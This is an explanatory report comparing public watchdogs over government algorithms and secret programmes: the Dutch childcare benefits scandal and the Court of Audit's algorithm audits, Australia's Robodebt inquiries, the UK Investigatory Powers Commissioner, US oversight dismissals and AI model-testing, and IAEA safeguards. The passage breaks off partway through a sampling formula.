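The EU's AI Act leaves much of the oversight of governments' algorithms to national bodies, some of which were doing this work before the Act existed. Two well-documented cases come from the Netherlands and Australia, where governments used automated checks to look for overpaid benefits and wrongly accused large numbers of people. Several public bodies then investigated, with different mandates and very different results.

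### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped the allowances of thousands of families and demanded money back, often because it had treated small mistakes as fraud. A computer model gave applications a risk score, which officials used to help decide whom to investigate. Amnesty International criticised the model in a report covered by DutchNews (2021) and found that the tax office's lack of transparency had left parents without an effective remedy.

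In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined only whether the tax office had handled personal data lawfully. It found that officials had used applicants' dual nationality to assess claims, look for organised fraud and calculate risk scores automatically. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the authority decided that none of these purposes required the information. The tax office should have deleted the nationality data by January 2014 but still held it for over 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020)).

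The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021. Its policy normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, but the authority considered this case too serious for that limit, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In April 2022 it fined the tax office another €3.7 million for keeping a secret blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). People on the list could not find out why they were on it, and being listed raised their risk score for childcare benefits, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database.

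A fine is a weak punishment for a ministry, because the money moves from one part of the state to another and taxpayers bear the cost. The findings probably mattered more, since they established officially that the tax office had discriminated. Even so, the authority warned in July 2024 that government agencies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against citizens (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

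### How the Netherlands Court of Audit tests an algorithm

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent state institution, not a court of law. It checks how ministries spend public money and whether their policies work. In January 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms, developed with many government organisations because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The accompanying report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), concluded that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens.

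The Court then used the framework to audit nine algorithms at nine organisations. It chose them through a risk analysis, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some were simple aids, such as one that helps to send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions, including one for housing benefit. Six of the nine failed to meet the basic requirements, according to the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

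| Area | What the auditors check | What went wrong in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is responsible for the algorithm | Two organisations had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. |
| Model and data | Whether the algorithm works as intended, without bias | The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. |
| Privacy | Whether the use of personal data is lawful and its risks are known | The national identity office had not assessed the privacy effects of an algorithm that checks passport photographs. |
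| IT controls | Who can change the algorithm or read its data | Weak controls created a risk of data leaks and unauthorised access. |

The framework also covers ethics, including whether people can understand a decision and object to it.

The Court deliberately looked for risky systems, so its finding that six out of nine failed can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the Dutch government. An algorithm could also fail without having harmed anyone. The police forecasting system may have been unbiased, but the police had no way of knowing. Switching an algorithm off is not always safer, either. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

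### The 2024 count of government AI

Auditors can only select risky systems if they know which systems exist. In 2024 the Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI they were using or had used. All of them replied, naming 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 experimental. The police had the most in use, with 23, and the employee benefits agency had ten, according to NL Times (2024).

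The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of the 433 systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433. The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify a system as low risk, because European law imposes stricter duties on high-risk ones. Most had described their systems as "minimal risk", but DutchNews (2024) notes that such systems can still pose risks to privacy.

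The count depended on what organisations chose to report, so it probably missed some systems. A parliamentary committee sent the government questions about the report, and the responsible minister had answered them by 8 November, about three weeks after publication (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024)). The Court does not appear to have repeated the count. In January 2025 it reported a similar problem with cloud computing, which ministries had started to use without thoroughly considering the risks.

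Dutch law gives the Netherlands Court of Audit access to ministries' records, including confidential ones. Ministries cannot choose their auditor or delay a report's publication until they approve of it. The Court makes recommendations to ministers and Parliament, but it cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm, compensate anyone or dismiss an official. In more serious cases it can lodge a formal objection under a statutory procedure, as it did at two ministries in 2025 (*Serious problems implementing government policy at 3 ministries*, 2025). Parliament then has to decide whether to hold the minister to account.

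### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. It did not use AI in any modern sense. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If someone did not reply to the department's letter, or could not fill the gaps in their records, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the period of employment.

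Suppose that Mia earned $13,000 in the first half of a tax year, at $1,000 a fortnight. (All amounts here are in Australian dollars.) She then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record gave the whole year as her period of employment, the system calculated:

$13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $500 per fortnight

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
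|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned each fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| What the system assumed | $500 | $500 |
| What she had apparently hidden | Irrelevant, as she claimed no benefits | $500 |

Suppose also that her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The system would conclude that the department had overpaid her by $200 each fortnight:

($500 − $100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

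At first, the department also automatically added a 10% recovery fee if a person did not respond, which would bring Mia's bill to $2,860 even though she owed nothing. The method is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

Under the earlier manual process, tax data revealed about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest. They could require employers to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the department stopped doing this and left people to find their own payslips, for periods as far back as 2010. It planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

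When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had asserted about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from them. By then the government had agreed to cancel the debts and return the money. Affected people received a further $112 million in compensation in 2022. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The scandal has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

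### The Ombudsman's inquiry in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a standing body that investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on its own initiative in January 2017. It had received 241 complaints about the new debts in three months. Its investigators visited the department, attended briefings and read key documents. The department paused the scheme to make improvements, and the Ombudsman reported in April.

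In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), criticised the scheme's confusing letters, poor telephone service and inadequate planning. He recognised that averaging could overstate the debts of people with irregular income. But he also examined the system's business rules and said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time.

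With that qualification, the finding meant little. Mia's $2,600 debt was "accurate" in this sense because the system had correctly applied its rule to the one figure it had. Glenn had checked the calculation against the department's rules, but the important question was whether the law allowed those rules.

The department accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which made the scheme easier to use, and resumed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on carrying them out. Later that year the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme.

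### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman asked the right legal question during the inquiry, and emails that later became public show why it did not get an honest answer. The emails appear in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by Australia's federal anti-corruption agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

Two departments were involved. Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for policy. In 2014 Social Services had received legal advice from its own lawyers that calculating benefits from averaged income might be inconsistent with the law. The events of early 2017 went as follows:

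1. On 24 January, a Social Services lawyer advised that averaging was lawful as a "last resort". She gave this advice on a general basis, without details of the data involved.
2. On 30 January, the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report. An official there told colleagues that they had a great opportunity to "effectively co-write" it. Another wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.
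3. On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present.
4. A department lawyer found the 2014 advice and said that the request covered it. Policy officials disagreed, and the department's reply of 23 February left it out.
5. The Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March the department supplied both pieces of advice, but claimed that the 2014 one concerned a different proposal, which the government had since revised.

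The claim was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman both by leaving out the advice and by giving the false explanation.

The Ombudsman's office also made mistakes. It had the 2014 advice a month before it published its report, and accepted the department's explanation of it. It could have asked for the instructions the lawyers had received in 2014, which showed that the proposal was essentially the same. It also did not use its compulsory powers for this request. A Social Services lawyer pointed out to colleagues in an email that the request was informal, and that a formal notice would leave very few grounds for withholding anything. Glenn's report still thanked Human Services for its cooperation.

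### What the Royal Commission could do differently

A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry that can compel evidence. The new government elected in May 2022 set one up that August to examine Robodebt, as it had promised during the campaign. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023.

| | Ombudsman | Royal Commission |
|---|---|---|
| What opened the inquiry | Its own decision, after complaints | A decision by a new government about its predecessor's scheme |
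| When | While the scheme existed | Over two years after the scheme had ended |
| Duration | About three months | Almost 11 months |
| Main sources of evidence | Complaints, briefings, site visits and documents that officials selected | 380 compulsory notices, over 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses |
| Conclusion on the debts | Accurate on the available information | Often inaccurate, and calculated by an unlawful method |

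The figures for the evidence come from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which held public hearings and streamed them online. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes Holmes's description of Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also criticised the Ombudsman's office.

By 2022 the government had conceded in court that the scheme was unlawful, but the public did not know who had realised this, when, or what they had done about it. The Royal Commission established that the Department of Social Services had warned about averaging before the scheme began, and that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

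An auditor using the Dutch framework could not have discovered this, but might have stopped the scheme sooner. Running an invented case like Mia's through the system takes a few minutes and shows that it produces a false debt, and the auditor would not need anyone's emails or proof that anyone had lied. But an AI census like the Dutch one might have missed Robodebt altogether, because Robodebt only did simple arithmetic.

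Finding out who knew also affected the victims' compensation. The 2021 settlement did not account for evidence the Commission later uncovered, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. The victims' lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved this in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and about 125,000 people had registered for a share. An audit showing only that the calculations were wrong would probably not have led to this payment, because the victims had already been compensated for the wrong debts.

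The Commission's main weakness was its dependence on politics, since there would probably have been no such inquiry if the previous government had won the 2022 election. The Ombudsman could start an investigation without anyone's permission, and a competent finding in April 2017 could have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts.

### The corruption investigation

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had opened only days earlier. In April 2024 the new agency decided to take no action. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the agency found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and that this was "officer misconduct". A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that the agency should investigate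 all of them. Without an outside inspector, the original decision would probably have stood.

A deputy commissioner with no conflict of interest led the investigation. She examined the six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings over 35 days. The report came out on 11 March 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The commission found serious corrupt conduct by two people, Wilson and Mark Withnell. Withnell, a Human Services manager, had deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

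Neither Wilson nor Withnell will face prosecution as a result. The agency made its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Australian law also bars prosecutors from using the most important evidence against them, which was their own statements to the agency's investigators. Withnell, for example, told investigators that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. The agency concluded that without such statements there would be reasonable doubt about what either had intended.

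Legal protection for candid accounts of AI incidents could likewise make it harder to convict someone who acted dishonestly. Investigators could reduce this problem by securing emails and logs before they question anyone, because documents that exist independently of the testimony may still be admissible.

### What Australia has changed

The list of recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) includes five about the Ombudsman:

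- a legal duty on agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation
- a power to obtain information equivalent to one that the Auditor-General already has
- supervision by each department's lawyers of its responses to the Ombudsman
- a log of the Ombudsman's communications with a department under investigation
- the power to refer matters to the tribunal that reviews government decisions.

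Parliament enacted the first two in a law that took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The second may prove more useful, because a duty to help is difficult to enforce against an official who has decided to deceive. Some of the deception in 2017 happened even though it may already have been a crime. Brookes reports in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* that the new powers include remote access to agencies' records. If investigators can search for a document themselves, it matters less whether an official thinks it is relevant.

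Progress on automated decisions has been much slower. The Royal Commission advised the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them. People could have automated decisions reviewed, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed that a new or existing body monitor and audit these decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. Its work would resemble the Dutch Court of Audit's work on algorithms, but overseeing automated decisions would be a permanent duty.

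The government accepted all the numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but neither the framework nor the auditing body exists yet. It consulted the public on a framework in 2024 and early 2025, and in July 2026 it again gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one. Officials have counted 46 Acts that already authorise automated decisions, with varying safeguards (Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*).

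In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)). From 10 December 2026, a smaller reform will require organisations covered by Australia's privacy law to disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. Someone in Mia's position could then learn that a computer had helped to calculate her debt, but she would still have to prove for herself that the debt was wrong.

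## Watchdogs over secret government uses of AI

Victims of the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals at least received a letter and could complain. If an intelligence agency's software wrongly links someone to terrorism, that person may never find out, and the agency can refuse to confirm that the software exists. An outside body can examine such a system only if its staff have security clearance and a legal right of access, and it can publish only part of what it learns. The UK has one of the most developed systems of outside oversight. The United States had a smaller oversight body until the president dismissed most of its members in January 2025.

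### The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees the use of covert powers such as interception, hacking and informants by about 600 public authorities, including the police and the three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years at a time, and can normally remove him only if both Houses of Parliament agree. Sir Brian Leveson holds the post.

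Oversight begins before an agency acts. For the agencies' most intrusive powers, a minister issues a warrant, and one of 13 judges who work for the commissioner must then approve it. In an emergency the judge can decide afterwards, within three working days. IPCO, the commissioner's office, reported in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that the judges considered more than 7,000 warrants and similar requests that year. They asked for clarification in 93 cases and refused 13.

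IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes the few refusals of the previous year to careful applications and rigorous judges. That may be right, but lenient judges would also refuse few applications. To test which explanation is correct, a second judge could decide a random sample of cases again without knowing the first result, in a version of the back-checks in Gujarat.

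IPCO inspects agencies after they have acted. Its inspectors interview staff and compare what an agency did with what its warrant allowed. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, of which 36 covered the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The total is a poor measure of thoroughness, because each team's visit counts as one inspection. Current and former staff can also take concerns directly to the commissioner, and three people or groups did so in 2024.

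The law obliges the authorities to give the commissioner the documents and help he needs. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office became the first authority to refuse the commissioner a document when it withheld assessments that its own applications had cited. The foreign secretary upheld the refusal on 3 July 2024, saying the documents fell outside the commissioner's remit. Leveson then used his compulsory powers to formally demand the papers from the new foreign secretary, who took office after that week's election, and received them in September. He insisted that his office, not the department, decides what is relevant. In the Robodebt inquiry, the Australian Ombudsman's staff let officials decide which documents were relevant, with much worse results.

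The agencies report most of their errors themselves. They reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. Of these, 113 concerned MI5's use of bulk personal datasets, which hold information on large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to the agency. Most of the 113 were typing mistakes found because MI5 had tightened its own checks, so the increase may reflect better detection rather than worse conduct.

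The commissioner has to tell a victim about an error only if it caused significant harm and telling her is in the public interest. *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* (McNamara, 2019) lists what the commissioner must weigh, including national security and the agencies' ability to keep working. A person could therefore suffer serious harm and not be told. No error met the definition in 2024. Four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

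### How the commissioner reports on secrets

The commissioner sends a yearly report to the prime minister, who consults IPCO and decides whether to leave anything out of the published version. In earlier years Leveson put the most sensitive matters in a separate confidential letter. He wrote none for 2024 because he could include everything in the main report. The report still took almost five months to reach Parliament.

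Some of the published assurances are strange. Ministers can secretly order telecommunications companies to take steps for national security. IPCO will not confirm that any such order exists, but says it is satisfied that the agencies have suitable policies for using them.

The commissioner can write two versions of a report, a closed one with the full findings and an open one. MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, in a case about an informant known as Agent X, and the commissioner's deputy investigated. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the closed version went to the prime minister, the home secretary and both courts on 6 July 2026, and the open version went to the government two days later. The judges, unlike the public, could then compare the full findings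 with what MI5 had told them. An AI investigator with secret evidence could also write two versions, provided that somebody independent of the government receives the closed one.

### What the reports contain about AI

IPCO has so far published more about how it will examine AI than about what it has found. IPCO (2025) set out its interest in March 2025, and wants to know whether AI lets authorities investigate more people or intrude further into their privacy. The 2024 report adds criteria for recognising AI, such as whether a system works autonomously, adapts to new information or generates text, images or predictions. Inspectors now use them to find AI in four places:

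- applications for warrants
- operations that a warrant authorises
- analysis of the data collected
- decisions to keep, share or delete that data.

The criteria cover AI features in ordinary office software as well as custom-built tools. But the report includes no count of AI systems and no findings on any of them, so the Dutch auditors' count of 433 civilian systems, though incomplete, is far more informative.

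IPCO has already disagreed with the government about training data. Since 2024 the law has applied lighter rules to datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government's draft guidance suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models could be relevant to deciding whether the lighter rules apply. IPCO accepted this, but warned that such use does not in itself suggest a low expectation of privacy and may suggest the opposite, depending on the model's purpose. The same law regulates agencies' access to datasets held by other organisations. IPCO expects that auditing this access will sometimes be technically impossible, or undesirable because it would create a record of whom the agencies had searched for.

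Six outside experts on IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel advise the commissioner and join some inspections, including visits to all three agencies in 2024. Computer Weekly asked whether so small a group of academics, former spies and engineers could keep up with the intelligence community. The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which is not official policy, lists questions to ask about a model. They include why simple rules would not do the job, whether people can realistically check the volume of results, whether results go into another model before a human sees them, and what consequences false positives and false negatives would have.

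The question about false positives matters most when a tool looks for a few people in a large population. Suppose that it scans 5 million accounts, 100 of which belong to terrorists. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

0.1% × 4,999,900 ≈ 5,000 innocent people

The tool wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, yet fewer than 2% of the people it flags are terrorists. An inspector would need to find out what else has to happen before an officer acts on a flag.

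The commissioner's report for 2025 included a real case of this general kind. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes how GCHQ's method for discovering unknown suspects failed because one internet application worked in an unusual way. The agency wrongly connected innocent people with terrorism, and officers stopped five of them at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometric data. IPCO has not linked the failure to AI. It concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, but outsiders cannot check this because IPCO did not name the application. Without an inspector, however, the public would probably never have heard about the stops.

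In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International argues that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps and that some uses of AI should be illegal. The group thinks the intelligence agencies probably use AI for translation, summaries and profiling, but had to infer much of this from other countries' practice and from what the tools can do. One gap is that the Act regulates ways of obtaining and holding data, so an AI system that draws only on public information may need no warrant and fall outside the commissioner's remit. In an independent review for the UK Government in 2023, David Anderson, a senior barrister, expected that new threats and technology, including AI, would probably require a completely new law for the 2030s.

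### What happens after a finding

The commissioner's strongest sanction is to refuse the next warrant, which he may hesitate to do when an agency is tracking terrorists. Otherwise he relies on persuasion. In 2023 he asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, laptops and other portable devices, and both were unable to find a considerable number of them. Three years later, according to Martin, GCHQ's estimated losses were "in the thousands", and Leveson was "disappointed" by how long the agency had taken to investigate. GCHQ calls the losses a record-keeping problem and says it has now taken all necessary steps.

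The government can also change a rule after a watchdog finds that an agency broke it. Official guidance told authorities not to invite telecommunications companies to hand over data voluntarily by relying on exemptions in privacy law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that their requests needed no exemption. Leveson rejected this and found that both had committed an error, though he admitted that strict obedience would be unworkable. The government then deleted that paragraph from the guidance, which may have been a sensible correction but is not what usually happens when an agency breaks a rule.

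The office also depends on money from the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants. Its allocation for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 it went from 15 judges working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, which cut their total working days by 23%. IPCO says this does not affect approvals, but it has warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

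The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB must approve the services' most intrusive operations in advance, and the CTIVD reviews them. In 2022 the CTIVD examined automated tools that search huge collections of personal data, some of it leaked, and concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for them. The same year it upheld a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and issued a binding order for the services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept for too long. Bits of Freedom had complained without being able to see the datasets, which the CTIVD could inspect.

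### The dismissals in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party. They can read classified records and question officials, but cannot stop a programme. In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the law did not authorise the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The board also found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

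On 27 January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members, who had refused to resign. One seat was already vacant, so only one Republican member remained. Without the three members needed for a quorum, the board cannot open new inquiries or issue reports in its own name.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute does not expressly protect board members from dismissal, but Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the board's purpose implied this protection, because members could hardly oversee a president who could fire them for doing so. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer. As of early December 2026, no decision returning the two to office appears to have been made public.

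Three days before he dismissed the board members, Trump had fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. For inspectors general, the law does require the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could have given notice and fired them again a month later.

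### Trump v. Slaughter and the argument over tenure

The Supreme Court decided the larger question on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy differences, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress cannot give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed many independent agencies.

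The constitutional argument for presidential control starts from Article II, which gives the executive power to one elected president. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* recounts that the Court pointed to a debate in the First Congress in 1789, when James Madison and others endorsed the view that the president may remove executive officers at will. The democratic argument is that voters can blame a president for what the government does only if he controls the people who do it, and that an official whom nobody can remove may be wrong for years without answering to anyone.

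The case for protected tenure is that some work needs expertise and distance from politics. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) describes the older model, in which several experts with staggered terms ran an agency beyond direct political control. The argument is stronger for watchdogs than for regulators. Trade commissioners make decisions that bind companies, so voters have a good claim to control them through the president. A watchdog over secret programmes only reviews them and reports what it finds, without binding anyone. The president has an obvious interest in choosing who reviews his programmes, and voters cannot hold him accountable for programmes they have never heard of.

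It is unclear whether the Court would accept this distinction. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. The privacy board could argue that it has no executive power because it only advises. It would also have to convince the Court that its members are protected from dismissal even though the statute doesn't mention dismissal.

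The ruling weakens the protection a statute could give against dismissals like those at the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the administration also removed in January 2025. A statute can still make an AI investigator permanent and give it powers and a budget. But if the investigator can subpoena companies, a court may well decide that it exercises executive power, and the president could then dismiss its head at will.

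Congress could avoid this by placing the investigator in the legislative branch, next to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes. The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed by Congress but not by the president. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a body led by such an officer could not license or fine anyone. It would not need those powers if it only investigated and made recommendations, as the National Transportation Safety Board does.

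### The confidential framework for testing AI models

The US government's power over AI developers has raised the same problem. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids agencies to require a licence, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials set benchmarks in a classified process, and the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

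Companies outside the process therefore cannot tell exactly what would bring a model into it. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño broadly supported the order but feared that officials could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against a company they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic welcomed the order. If officials did treat one company more harshly than another, outsiders could not compare the two cases.

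On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the document only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs it to write its own rules. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

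No body has the specific task of checking how officials use the framework. Several could examine part of it:

| Body | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Demand documents and hold closed hearings | The majority decides whether to act, and members cannot freely publish classified material. |
| Government Accountability Office | Audit the agencies involved and read their records | It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. |
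| Inspectors general | Investigate their own departments | The president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds. |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Review counterterrorism programmes | It has no quorum, and testing AI models is probably outside its mandate. |
| Courts | Order the release of documents or hear a company's complaint | Classified information and trade secrets are exempt from release, and a company may not want to sue the officials who test its models. |

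The inspectors general are the most natural choice, since they have staff with security clearances and already work inside the departments. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose inspector general, Robert Storch, was among those Trump fired. Each inspector general would also see only their own department's part of a process that several run jointly. Congress has the broadest powers, and the Democrats who promised to investigate AI companies starting in January could put the same questions to officials. As of early December 2026, no inquiry into the framework by any of these bodies appears to have become public. The White House accord of September provides outside auditors for the companies but not for the government.

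A cleared reviewer could test Londoño's worry without revealing any benchmark. She would list every model the government considered, with its scores, whether the NSA designated it and how many days the review took, and then look for companies that waited longer than their models' scores explained. The published version could give the number of models reviewed, the average delay and the number of unexplained differences, much as IPCO publishes totals for warrants that remain secret.

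## Nuclear inspections by the IAEA and proposals for an AI inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that reports to the United Nations, examines states on behalf of other states. A national watchdog, by contrast, belongs to the state it examines, which can often cut its budget or dismiss its head. IAEA inspectors check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, under a system called safeguards. The agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI are modelled on the IAEA.

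### How the agency checks a state

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Each signs an agreement with the IAEA based on a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities.

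The state begins by declaring what material it has, where it keeps it and how its facilities are designed. Inspectors compare each design with the actual building. The operators then keep accounts of the material, and at the end of each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and finds 109 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it. Training slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory recommend adding up these differences over time, because someone could steal a small amount every year. Inspectors also check the operator's figures by reading the plant's records, counting the containers, measuring the radiation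 from some of them and sending samples to a laboratory.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, inspectors may have to start over.

How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a bomb. According to IAEA training material, the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for material that is ready for use in a weapon, such as highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months for similar material in spent reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment.

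| Type of visit | Purpose | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | To check the accounts at declared facilities | 24 hours for some facilities, a week for others |
| Design verification | To compare a building with its declared design | One week |
| Special inspection | To get information that routine inspections and the state's explanations have not provided | None fixed; "as promptly as possible" |
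| Complementary access | To look for undeclared material or activities | 24 hours, or sometimes two |

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the first three notice periods from the standard agreement and calls inspections "hardly surprising". The last notice period, from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, applies only in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement. The host state may send officials with the inspectors as long as the officials do not cause delays.

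### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they pick some at random. A standard approximation gives the number they need:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

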